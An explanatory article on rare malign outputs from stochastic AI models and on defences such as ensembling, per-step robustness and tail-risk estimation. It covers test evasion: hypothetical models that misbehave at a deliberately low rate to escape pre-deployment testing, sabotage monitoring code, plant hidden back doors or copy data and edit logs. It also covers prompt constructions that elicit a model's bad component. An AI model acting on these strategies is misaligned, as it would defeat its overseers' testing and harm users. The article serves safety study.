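# Rare malign outputs from stochastic AI models: ensembling and per-step robustness as defences

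## What is a rare malign output, and when is randomness its cause?

A rare malign output occurs when an AI model that has behaved well a great many times works competently toward a harmful goal that nobody intended. A coding assistant might write sound programs for months and then, once, hide a working back door in one of them. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow even if nothing else has changed. A small chance of a bad answer matters because people use these models so heavily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, and so produces one harmful output a day on average.

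### How a model draws its output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text as input.

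Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 9, 7 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.011%, so the third token turns up roughly once in 9,200 draws. It turns up about once in 67 million draws at temperature 0.5 and once in 124 at temperature 2. Its probability never reaches zero at any temperature above zero, because an exponential is always positive.

Many operators cut off this tail. In top-p sampling, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold $p$, and draws from those. With a threshold of 0.95, the third token in the example can no longer appear. Unlikely texts can still appear. Suppose a response reaches a bad ending through four forks, and at each fork the bad branch has a 10% chance and the good one 90%. Every bad branch survives the cut, so the whole path has a probability of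 1 in 10,000 even though no single token along it looks unusual.

Outputs still vary in practice at temperature 0, even though the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy sampling), which in theory removes chance. Horace He explained the main reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order changes with the number of user requests a server processes together in a batch, which depends on the load. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digits can decide which one is chosen.

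He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With computing routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced similar divergences to the precision of the number format. Their remedy stores the model's weights as 16-bit numbers but does all the arithmetic in 32-bit.

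So an operator can make a model almost fully repeatable, but this doesn't guarantee that it is safe. If a model that uses greedy decoding fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time.

### Steps and their failure probabilities

A step is one decision by the system, such as a chatbot's reply to a message or a coding agent's command to delete a file. A long task may contain thousands of steps, and each step usually contains many tokens.

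The per-input failure probability $\theta(x)$ is the chance that the model's output on a fixed input $x$ is malign, when only the model's own randomness varies. If running the same prompt 10,000 times yields two malign outputs, the estimate of $\theta(x)$ for that prompt is 1 in 5,000. Angell and colleagues estimate the same kind of quantity for harmful outputs instead of malign ones, and call it "query-risk".

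The per-step failure probability $\varepsilon$ averages $\theta(x)$ over the inputs that the system meets in use:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\theta(x)]$$

If half of a model's inputs have $\theta(x) = 0$ and the other half have $\theta(x) = 2$ in 10,000, then $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000. Because $\varepsilon$ is an average over inputs, it depends on the setting in which the model is used as well as on the model itself. The same model has a higher $\varepsilon$ among users who look for its weaknesses than among users who want help with a spreadsheet, even though $\theta(x)$ is the same for every input $x$ in both settings.

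### Malign and benign failures

The word "malign" follows a distinction that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a situation. It may behave erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it. An agent that wipes a database because it misread a folder name has failed in this way. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal, as when an agent copies the database to an outside server and then edits the logs to hide the copying.

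Christiano thought benign failures could still be harmful, because incompetence in a person or an AI can do enormous damage when the stakes are high. Unlike malign failures, though, benign failures do not systematically push the world toward outcomes that people would reject. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case, and much of his optimism rested on the narrower goal of avoiding malign failures.

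He also admitted that the line is not always sharp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will find strategies that exploit the error, so a small misunderstanding leads to powerful optimisation against the person. Christiano hoped the boundary would be sharper for systems built to accept correction rather than to find the best possible action, but he called this highly speculative.

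*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. Mistakes involve no adversary, and the paper argues that ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, can drastically reduce the risk from them. That argument applies poorly to malign failures, because the system being tested may itself be the adversary and may use its competence to pass the tests.

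Experiments usually measure harmful outputs, meaning those that a judge or an automatic classifier marks as harmful, whatever the cause. They rarely measure malign outputs directly. In the main experiment of Angell and colleagues, a classifier gives each response one of five scores between 0 and 1, and scores of 0.75 or higher count as harmful. One of their test requests asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. A model that complies has produced a harmful output, but Christiano's scheme classes this as a benign failure because the model has served an outside attacker. Most of the harmful outputs found by such tests are benign failures of this kind.

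Harmful outputs are a much wider class than malign ones, so a measured rate of harm is not a rate of malign behaviour. The measurement can also miss malign outputs. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that their judge fails to detect. A well-hidden back door is the kind of output a classifier would miss.

### Bad inputs and bad draws

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 can arise in two different ways. For example, two models might each take a million steps, with a different input at every step.

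The first model has bad inputs. It fails every time on 100 of the million inputs, perhaps because they contain some odd phrase, so $\theta(x) = 1$ on those and $\theta(x) = 0$ on all the others. The second model's failures come from bad draws, and $\theta(x)$ is 1 in 10,000 on every input. For both models $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and the total is about 100 malign outputs, so someone who saw only the totals could not tell the models apart.

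Running the same input again distinguishes bad inputs from bad draws. If the input was bad, the second attempt fails like the first, but if only the draw was bad, the second attempt is almost certainly fine. Randomness is the cause of a malign output in the sense that another draw on the same input would probably have gone well.

The difference shows up in testing. If a tester picks 1,000 inputs at random and runs each once, the chance of seeing a failure is about 9.5% for either model. If the tester runs each input 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure rises above 99.99% for the model with bad draws. It stays at about 9.5% for the model with bad inputs, because the extra runs only repeat the same answers. To find failures in that model, the tester needs more inputs or a clever way to search for the bad ones.

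The two models also need different defences. Suppose the system draws three outputs for each input and fails only if at least two of them are malign. The model with bad draws then averages about 0.03 failures over the million steps instead of 100. The model with bad inputs still fails 100 times, because an input that makes one draw malign makes all three malign. A filter that recognises the odd phrase would prevent all of that model's failures but none of the other's, because no phrase triggers them.

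Greedy sampling would remove most bad draws, because an output with a 1 in 10,000 chance is seldom the one produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. It does not help with bad inputs, and it removes the benefit of drawing three times, because all three outputs would be the same, barring rounding effects.

Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them with one greedy response per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% with 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1. So for this model, a few requests fail even without random sampling, and most fail occasionally with it. The probability of a harmful answer can also change greatly with the wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's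 Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases it was 0.19, which is closer to a bad input than a bad draw.

### Variance is not innocence

Statisticians have an old tool for separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to language models. They put the same task to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

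$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent.

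The measure applies exactly to the two models above. We score each output 1 if it is malign and 0 if it is not, and use squared error. An input with failure probability $\theta$ then has squared bias $\theta^2$ and variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, which sum to $\theta$. The error-incoherence is therefore 0 for the model with bad inputs and 0.9999 for the model with bad draws.

Hägele and colleagues also tested how averaging affects bias and variance. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. The failures in this test were only wrong answers to exam questions, but the arithmetic behind the result does not depend on the kind of failure.

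In tests on 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, they found that variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. They infer, less convincingly, that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a hypothetical model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Its incoherence is almost total, but we cannot infer from this whether it will pursue goals contrary to its users' interests.

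The critique is right on this point, and rare malign outputs are the clearest case. A model that plants a competent back door once in 10,000 draws scores 0.9999 for incoherence, however purposeful the back door is. Whether a failure is random and whether it is malign are separate questions. A high share of variance is good news for anyone who plans to draw several outputs and compare them, but it doesn't indicate how bad the outlier will be.

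### Two defences and their vocabulary

One defence trains the model to make each step less likely to fail, which lowers $\varepsilon$. The other combines several outputs so that a single failure does not decide what the system does. Christiano called the aim of this second defence reliability amplification, and distinguished it from security amplification, which means making bad inputs harder to find.

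An ensemble is a set of samples, copies or models whose outputs the system combines into one decision, such as three samples from one model combined by majority vote. Members fail independently if one member's failure does not change the chance that another fails. If two members each fail independently once in 10,000 steps, they fail together once in 100 million steps. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several members fail at once, such as an odd phrase that three copies of a model all read.

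An ensemble may also abstain, giving no output or passing the decision to a human, when too few of its members agree. For example, if two models approve a bank transfer and a third rejects it, the system holds the payment and refers it to a clerk.

Some guarantees for ensembles need a way to say how close two models are. The total variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

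$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01. If a model's output distribution is within 0.0001 of that of a second model that never produces malign outputs, the first model's chance of producing a malign output is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever form the output takes.

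## Why might a model misbehave with small probability on every input?

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model that samples without a cut-off can produce any text its vocabulary can spell, even a working plan for stealing its own weights in reply to a harmless question. But this guarantees only probabilities far too small to matter, so a malign output that turns up once in a million steps must have some other cause.

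### Chance alone

Suppose a back door needs 20 particular tokens, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in the right place, regardless of the tokens before it. The chance of getting all 20 is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. A system that had written a million programs a second since the Big Bang would have written fewer than $10^{24}$ programs. Even if a trillion different back doors would work, the odds against writing even one in that time would be about 20,000 to one.

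Every long text is improbable, including the good ones. An ordinary answer of 500 tokens, each with an 80% chance, has a probability of about $3.5 \times 10^{-49}$. So a tiny probability for one particular malign text is little evidence that malign texts are rare overall. The argument has to be that all malign texts together are a negligible share of what random slips produce, because nearly all slips produce typos, odd words or broken code.

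The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* claims that catastrophes are so complex that AI systems "cannot randomly stumble into catastrophic actions". It counts behaviour as catastrophic only if it must never happen even once, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify. Smaller harms can come from noise. If an agent answers a fraudulent payment request with the single word "approve" or "reject", one unlucky token can send the money. That error is still benign, because nothing in the system was competently working toward the theft.

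If chance can't produce a complex malign act, then a model that produces one even once in a billion steps must contain something that makes the act much more likely than chance would. To find it, we can look at the assumption behind the multiplication above, that each bad token stays unlikely after the ones before it. The Alignment Research Center gives a small example of how wrong such an assumption can be. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again, and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but an estimator that treats them as independent coin tosses puts the chance of a match at 50%.

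### One unlucky word

Tokens in a text depend heavily on each other, because the model reads everything it has written so far before it writes the next one. Take a request that the model should refuse. Suppose the chance that it opens with a word of agreement is 1 in 1,000, and that after such an opening each of the next 200 tokens continues the harmful answer with probability 99%. The full harmful answer then has a probability of

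$$0.001 \times 0.99^{200} \approx 0.00013,$$

or about 1 in 7,500. If all 201 tokens had been separate accidents at 1 in 1,000 each, the probability would have been $10^{-603}$.

The failure rate depends heavily on how readily the model recovers from a bad opening. If the model has a 95% chance of continuing the bad answer at each token, instead of 99%, it produces that answer about once in 28 million attempts. A developer can reduce the failure rate by making the bad opening rarer or by training the model to stop and change course after one.

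*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes the same dependence in the other direction. If a model refuses a user's request for a racist statement, the refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next and makes it more likely to refuse for the rest of the conversation.

This mechanism is most plausible when a small change in the output could lead to a harmful continuation, as when the user has asked for one. It is less convincing for a request about a spreadsheet, because no single odd word makes sabotage a natural continuation unless the model already has some tendency toward sabotage that the word can trigger.

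### A good policy and a bad one

Paul Christiano modelled such a tendency in 2016, in the essay that introduced reliability amplification. He was considering schemes that build a strong agent out of many weaker ones, where a single bad one can make the whole system go wrong. If ten agents each go wrong 1% of the time, at least one of them will go wrong about 10% of the time.

His definition, which he called crude, uses the total variation distance. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation the agent may meet. An agent is ε-close to benign if the distribution from which its policy comes lies within total variation distance ε of some distribution that contains only benign policies. We can picture this as a lottery:

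$$A = (1-\varepsilon)\,G + \varepsilon\,Q$$

Two distributions at distance $\varepsilon$ share $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability. If one of them is benign, the shared part is benign too, because it contains only policies that the benign distribution can produce. The definition guarantees nothing about the remaining $\varepsilon$, so the cautious assumption is that all of it is adversarial. Under that assumption, the agent gets an aligned policy from $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and an adversarial one from $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$.

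Without the lottery, a malign plan of 200 tokens would take 200 separate accidents, but with it, a single draw can select a malign policy that writes the whole plan competently. If the chance ε of drawing such a policy is 1 in 10,000, the agent carries out malign plans about once in 10,000 draws, however long the plans are.

The formula doesn't specify when the draw happens, and a lot depends on this. The model might in effect draw afresh for every response, or once at the start of a long task. The draw might also happen in training, if one training run in 10,000 produces a malign model. Then, if a company trains one model and copies it a million times, the copies are either all good or all bad, and asking the same model again provides no new information. Christiano used a distribution over policies and the single policy that results from averaging it interchangeably. The average is the same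 in all of these cases, but only a fresh draw for each response gives a particular model a small failure probability on each input.

### Why would failure not depend on the input?

A reader of the essay objected that Christiano's scheme, in which several agents vote, seems to need agents that have only a small chance of failing on any given input. If an agent is very likely to fail on some input, most of the voters will fail on it too, and voting makes the result worse. The reader thought the scheme might be meant for a different kind of failure, a change in the agent's motives that makes it stop accepting correction. But the most likely cause of such a change is presumably a particular input, so it is unclear why no input would cause it almost every time. One possible answer is that the agent starts out so simple, and sees such small inputs, that it always accepts correction. The reader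 pointed out that this assumption would rule out failure altogether, making the scheme unnecessary.

Christiano replied that his definition requires the agent to be ε-close to a policy that is benign on all inputs. A policy that behaves well on most inputs but fails on a small fraction of them does not qualify as benign, and security amplification is meant to deal with that case.

The reply makes the scheme consistent but requires a very strong premise. If a model is ε-close to a policy that is benign everywhere, then $\theta(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every input $x$. A model that always fails on one input in a trillion and never on the rest has a tiny average failure rate, but its distance from any benign policy is 1, the largest possible, because a benign policy never fails on that input. Real models also do badly by this standard if we count merely harmful outputs as failures. Angell and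 colleagues estimate that Phi-4 answers a single paraphrase harmfully with probability 0.19, which would put it at least 0.19 away from any model that never gives a harmful answer.

The reply also doesn't explain why we should expect training to produce an agent that fails at the same small rate on every input. Christiano's definition only describes such an agent.

### What a small bad component does under pressure

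Wolf and colleagues study a mixture much like Christiano's, with one change: the input can alter the odds. They write the model's distribution over texts as

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

where $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. The mixture covers whole texts, so the model has in effect drawn one component for the entire text, and each further sentence is evidence about which one it was. After a text $s$, the weight of the bad component is

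$$w(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}}$$

Bayes' rule gives the bad component's weight after the model reads a prompt. Suppose its initial weight, α, is one in a million, and the prompt consists of three sentences, each 100 times more likely under the bad component than under the good one. The three factors of 100 multiply to a million, which offsets the initial one in a million, so the bad component now has about half the weight.

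When the model writes unprompted, drawing one token at a time from an exact mixture gives the same distribution of texts as first drawing a component, as in the lottery, and then writing with it. An early bad word is evidence that the bad component was drawn, and bad texts still make up a share α of the total. This changes when a user types the bad sentences, because the model then receives that evidence without the unlikely draw that would normally have produced it.

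Their main theorem makes this precise. It rests on four assumptions:

- Every sentence has a true score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question.
- The model is a mixture of the form above, with α greater than zero.
- The bad component stays bad: after every possible prompt, the average score of its next sentence is at most some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from $P_-$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P_+$ from $P_-$ for the next sentence is on average greater than a fixed number β. (This divergence is the average logarithm of how much likelier the sentence is under $P_-$.)

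Under these assumptions, for every tolerance $\eta > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's next sentence has an average score below $\gamma + \eta$. A prompt of this many sentences is enough, with natural logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

The prompt is built from sentences drawn from the bad component itself. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. With β = 5, η = 0.01 and α at one in a billion, six sentences suffice. If further training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, seven suffice. Drawing $n$ responses and keeping the best-scoring one doesn't help much either, because it adds only $\log n/\beta$ to the required length, which is less than one sentence for 100 responses at this β.

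Wolf and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this using Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta had trained to be helpful and harmless. Nobody knows how to extract a bad component from a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy on statements that show a bad form of a trait such as agreeableness. They then prompted the original model with sentences from the stand-in. As the prompts grew longer, the original's outputs became more like the stand-in's. From a fitted curve, they estimated the turning point at about three sentences, close to where the model began to misbehave. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence. From several experiments, they estimated that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30, which means α is between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion.

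The experiment supports the mechanism, though a model fine-tuned to behave badly may differ from whatever causes bad behaviour in the original. In the same tests, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires more than a small nonzero probability of bad behaviour. One bad sentence must also make the next more likely. Their abstract is broader, describing the result, within the limits of the framework, as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. The theorem does not apply, for example, to a model that writes a bad sentence once in a million sentences regardless of what came before, and no prompt can raise that model's chance of misbehaving. If the model had a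 component of weight $w$ that always wrote bad sentences, it would produce $n$ bad sentences in a row with probability at least $w$. The actual probability is $10^{-6n}$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so $w$ must be zero. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how far real models split into components of this sort.

Still, a malign tendency is more likely to be coherent than to consist of isolated slips, since pursuing a goal competently takes more than one sentence. This gives some support to the reader who doubted Christiano's premise, because a model with a coherent bad component may have a tiny chance of failing on ordinary inputs and a chance close to 1 on a few unusual ones.

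### Rare on purpose

A model might also misbehave rarely because it has bad aims and rare misbehaviour serves them. The Alignment Research Center notes that an AI system typically spends more time in deployment than in training. A system that could not tell training from deployment might therefore act catastrophically at a constant rate, low enough that it probably never does so in training but high enough that it probably does at some point in deployment. Suppose developers observe a model for a million steps and then deploy it for ten billion. If it misbehaves once in every 100 million steps on average, the developers have about a 1% chance of seeing a bad act before deployment, and the model commits about 100 afterwards.

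To misbehave deliberately with small probability on every input, a model would have to act at a chosen low rate. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that current frontier models can do this when told to. This ability is not evidence that any model aims to misbehave in this way.

A model with bad aims can also have a small failure rate by mistake. If it tries to behave well whenever it is being tested, but mistakes one test in a million for real use, it will misbehave in about one test in a million. The Alignment Research Center suggests that even a rough estimate of such a tiny rate could distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one, whose rate of catastrophic behaviour should be close to zero for the complexity reasons given above. It acknowledges that this may not work if the people or programs judging the outputs have no chance of recognising the bad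 act, or if the model is waiting for one particular input that the testers cannot construct.

A model that misbehaves on purpose has little reason to do so equally often on every input, since it may gain a lot by sabotaging the code that monitors it but nothing by sabotaging a recipe. Its failure probability would probably be near zero on most inputs and highest on those where the stakes are high. The average ε could therefore be reassuringly low even if a few thousand steps out of a billion caused most of the damage.

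### Does greedy decoding remove the problem?

If the danger comes from random sampling, an operator could try greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise by always picking the most likely token. A word of agreement with a 1 in 1,000 chance would never be chosen over a more likely refusal. A bad component with a weight of one in a million has almost no influence on which token is most likely, unless two good candidates are almost equally likely.

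Greedy decoding protects against the bad option only while that option is less likely. Wolf and colleagues remark that their adversarial prompts also work under greedy decoding, because after such a prompt the whole model has converged on the bad component and its most likely next words are bad.

Some randomness also remains because rounding errors vary with a server's load. Thinking Machines illustrates such errors with eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user doesn't see or control other people's requests, so to that user the variation is effectively random. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on Thinking Machines' work and describes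 a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models.

Rounding errors can only swap tokens with nearly equal scores, so they will not make the model pick a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But when a good and a bad continuation are nearly tied, the failure rate need not be small. If the rarer answer about Feynman's birthplace had been malign, the model would have failed on 0.8% of attempts at that input, even at temperature zero.

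Deterministic arithmetic would close this gap too, and then every input would either always fail or never fail. Yet the operator might notice no difference, because requests in real use hardly ever have identical dates, names, ticket numbers and spacing, and any of these differences can make a model misbehave if it is already close to doing so. The Alignment Research Center sets up its problem this way, with a fixed model that has no randomness of its own and a probability of catastrophe that comes entirely from the random choice of input. A helpdesk model that fails on one ticket number in 10,000, by some unknown rule, produces the same failure statistics as a model that fails at random at the same rate. Repeating the same ticket would distinguish the two, but the deterministic model may well succeed if the operator changes the ticket number first.

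## How often does it happen in current models, and how is it measured?

The simplest way to learn how often a model fails on an input is to repeat the input and count the failures. Angell and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and four other small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection for testing chatbots, and sent each one to each model 10,000 times. None of the requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training.

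| Model | Developer | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from one request to 56. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe from their greedy responses alone, but they differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 draws.

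The last column gives, very roughly, the share of requests whose harm probability, meaning the chance that a single response is harmful, is above 1 in 10,000. If a request's harm probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 draws will include at least one harmful response 63% of the time. At 1 in 1,000 this is practically certain, and at 1 in 100,000 it happens about 10% of the time. The column is not a failure rate, because it doesn't show how far above 1 in 10,000 the harm probabilities are.

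With this many draws, small errors by the judge, a small language model fine-tuned from Google's Gemma-2B, also matter. If it mistook one refusal in 10,000 for a harmful response, 63% of requests would appear in the last column even for a model that always refused. About 82% of requests to Olmo had no response marked harmful in 10,000, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo could be at most about one in 50,000 if the false alarms were spread evenly over its responses. The judge may do worse on other models, whose refusals are worded differently. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

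These are also small models answering single messages. Angell and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models that reason at length before answering, or agents that work over many turns. The requests were themselves harmful, so nearly all the failures are benign in Christiano's sense.

They also ran a smaller test with innocent but leading questions, 20 that might get a model to flatter the user and 20 that might get it to invent facts. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that does not exist. They write that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing either behaviour, but they leave estimates for realistic everyday prompts to future work.

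### Other wordings of the same request

Repeating a request ten thousand times tests only one wording, and people rarely word a request the same way twice. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to paraphrase each request 25 times. It refused to paraphrase four requests about biosecurity, which left 309. They estimated the probability of a harmful response to each paraphrase, using a method that needs fewer samples.

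Paraphrasing the request changed many of the estimates by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful output was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst paraphrase. For the same request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from zero to 14%.

Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy, so the result needs checking with fresh responses. This was done for a subset of 100 requests, with 100 new responses to each original and 100 to its worst paraphrase. Switching to the worst paraphrase raised the share of requests with at least one harmful response from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is clearly real, although some paraphrases also soften the request.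 In one, the user no longer mentions wanting to "trick" a shop into a refund.

A few bad wordings can dominate the average. If 24 of the 25 paraphrases of the request about xenophobic attitudes were as safe for Phi-4 as the original, the one at 0.19 would still raise the average to 0.0076, about 8,000 times the figure for the original wording. Measuring only the original wording, however precisely, would then miss nearly all of the risk.

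### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a tester runs $N$ independent trials and sees no failure. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. We can ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record becomes a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a model produces no failures in $N$ trials, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about $3/N$. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. To show that it is below 1 in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million trials with no failures, or about 474 million with one failure.

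Running one input three hundred million times bounds $\theta(x)$ for that input alone. A tester can instead bound the average $\varepsilon$ by running three hundred million different inputs once each, but only if they are sampled from the same distribution as inputs in real use.

Measuring a rate takes more trials than bounding it. If a model gives 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. To get the typical error down to 10% of the rate, the tester needs about 100 failures, which takes a million draws when the rate is 1 in 10,000.

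Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991), writing at NASA, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the sort of reliability required of life-critical systems. Such a program runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years. One failure is also weak evidence. To reliably distinguish this program from one ten times worse, a tester would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

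Their program was deterministic, and its failures looked random only because its inputs were random, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that samples its words.

Getting enough trials is easier for a popular chatbot than it was for aircraft. People send language models billions of requests a day, so 300 million trials might take only hours. But those trials happen after release, when a failure does real damage, and something has to check every output. If the checker catches only half of the malign outputs, the tester needs 600 million clean trials. If it raises one false alarm per million outputs, people have to examine 300 false alarms in 300 million trials before they can call the record clean.

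Butler and Finelli also looked at two ways to avoid the long wait. One was to fix bugs as they were found and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six successive versions. They projected that it would reach one failure in a billion hours after 17 fixes, assuming it handled only one input a minute. But the seventeenth bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

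Another was to run several separately written versions, measure each one's moderate failure rate, and multiply the rates. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes two fail together once in 10 million hours, the calculated reliability is too good by a factor of more than 300, and a tester could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. Measuring how often an ensemble's members fail together is therefore as hard as measuring the failure rate of a single very reliable system.

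### Drawing from a worse model

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by taking them from a different model that fails often, then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call the second model the proposal. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under test gives response $y$ to some fixed request, and $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal gives it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The harm probability $r$ is then

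$$\begin{aligned} r &= \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) \\ &= \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) \\ &= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right] \end{aligned}$$

The second line multiplies and divides by $q(y)$, which is valid as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the tested model can. The third line rewrites this sum as an average over the proposal's responses. In practice, the tester draws responses from the proposal, weights each harmful one by $p(y)/q(y)$ and each harmless one by zero, and averages the weights.

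Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9999, gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00008 and gives harmful answer B with probability 0.00002. Its harm probability is 1 in 10,000. The proposal refuses half the time, gives A 30% of the time and gives B 20% of the time. Each A then has a weight of $0.00008/0.3 \approx 0.000267$ and each B a weight of $0.00002/0.2 = 0.0001$. In 100 draws we expect 30 As and 20 Bs, so the estimate is

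$$\frac{30 \times 0.000267 + 20 \times 0.0001}{100} \approx 0.0001$$

The draws won't split exactly this way, but the typical error with 100 draws is only about 12%. The tester would need about 750,000 draws from the model itself to get the same precision.

The tester needs fewer draws because each one provides more information. When the tester draws from the model itself, almost every response is a refusal, so the estimate depends on the few harmful responses that happen to turn up. Half of the proposal's responses are harmful, and each moves the estimate only slightly. An ideal proposal would give only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tested model does. Every weight would then equal $r$ and a single draw would give the exact answer, but building such a proposal requires already knowing $r$.

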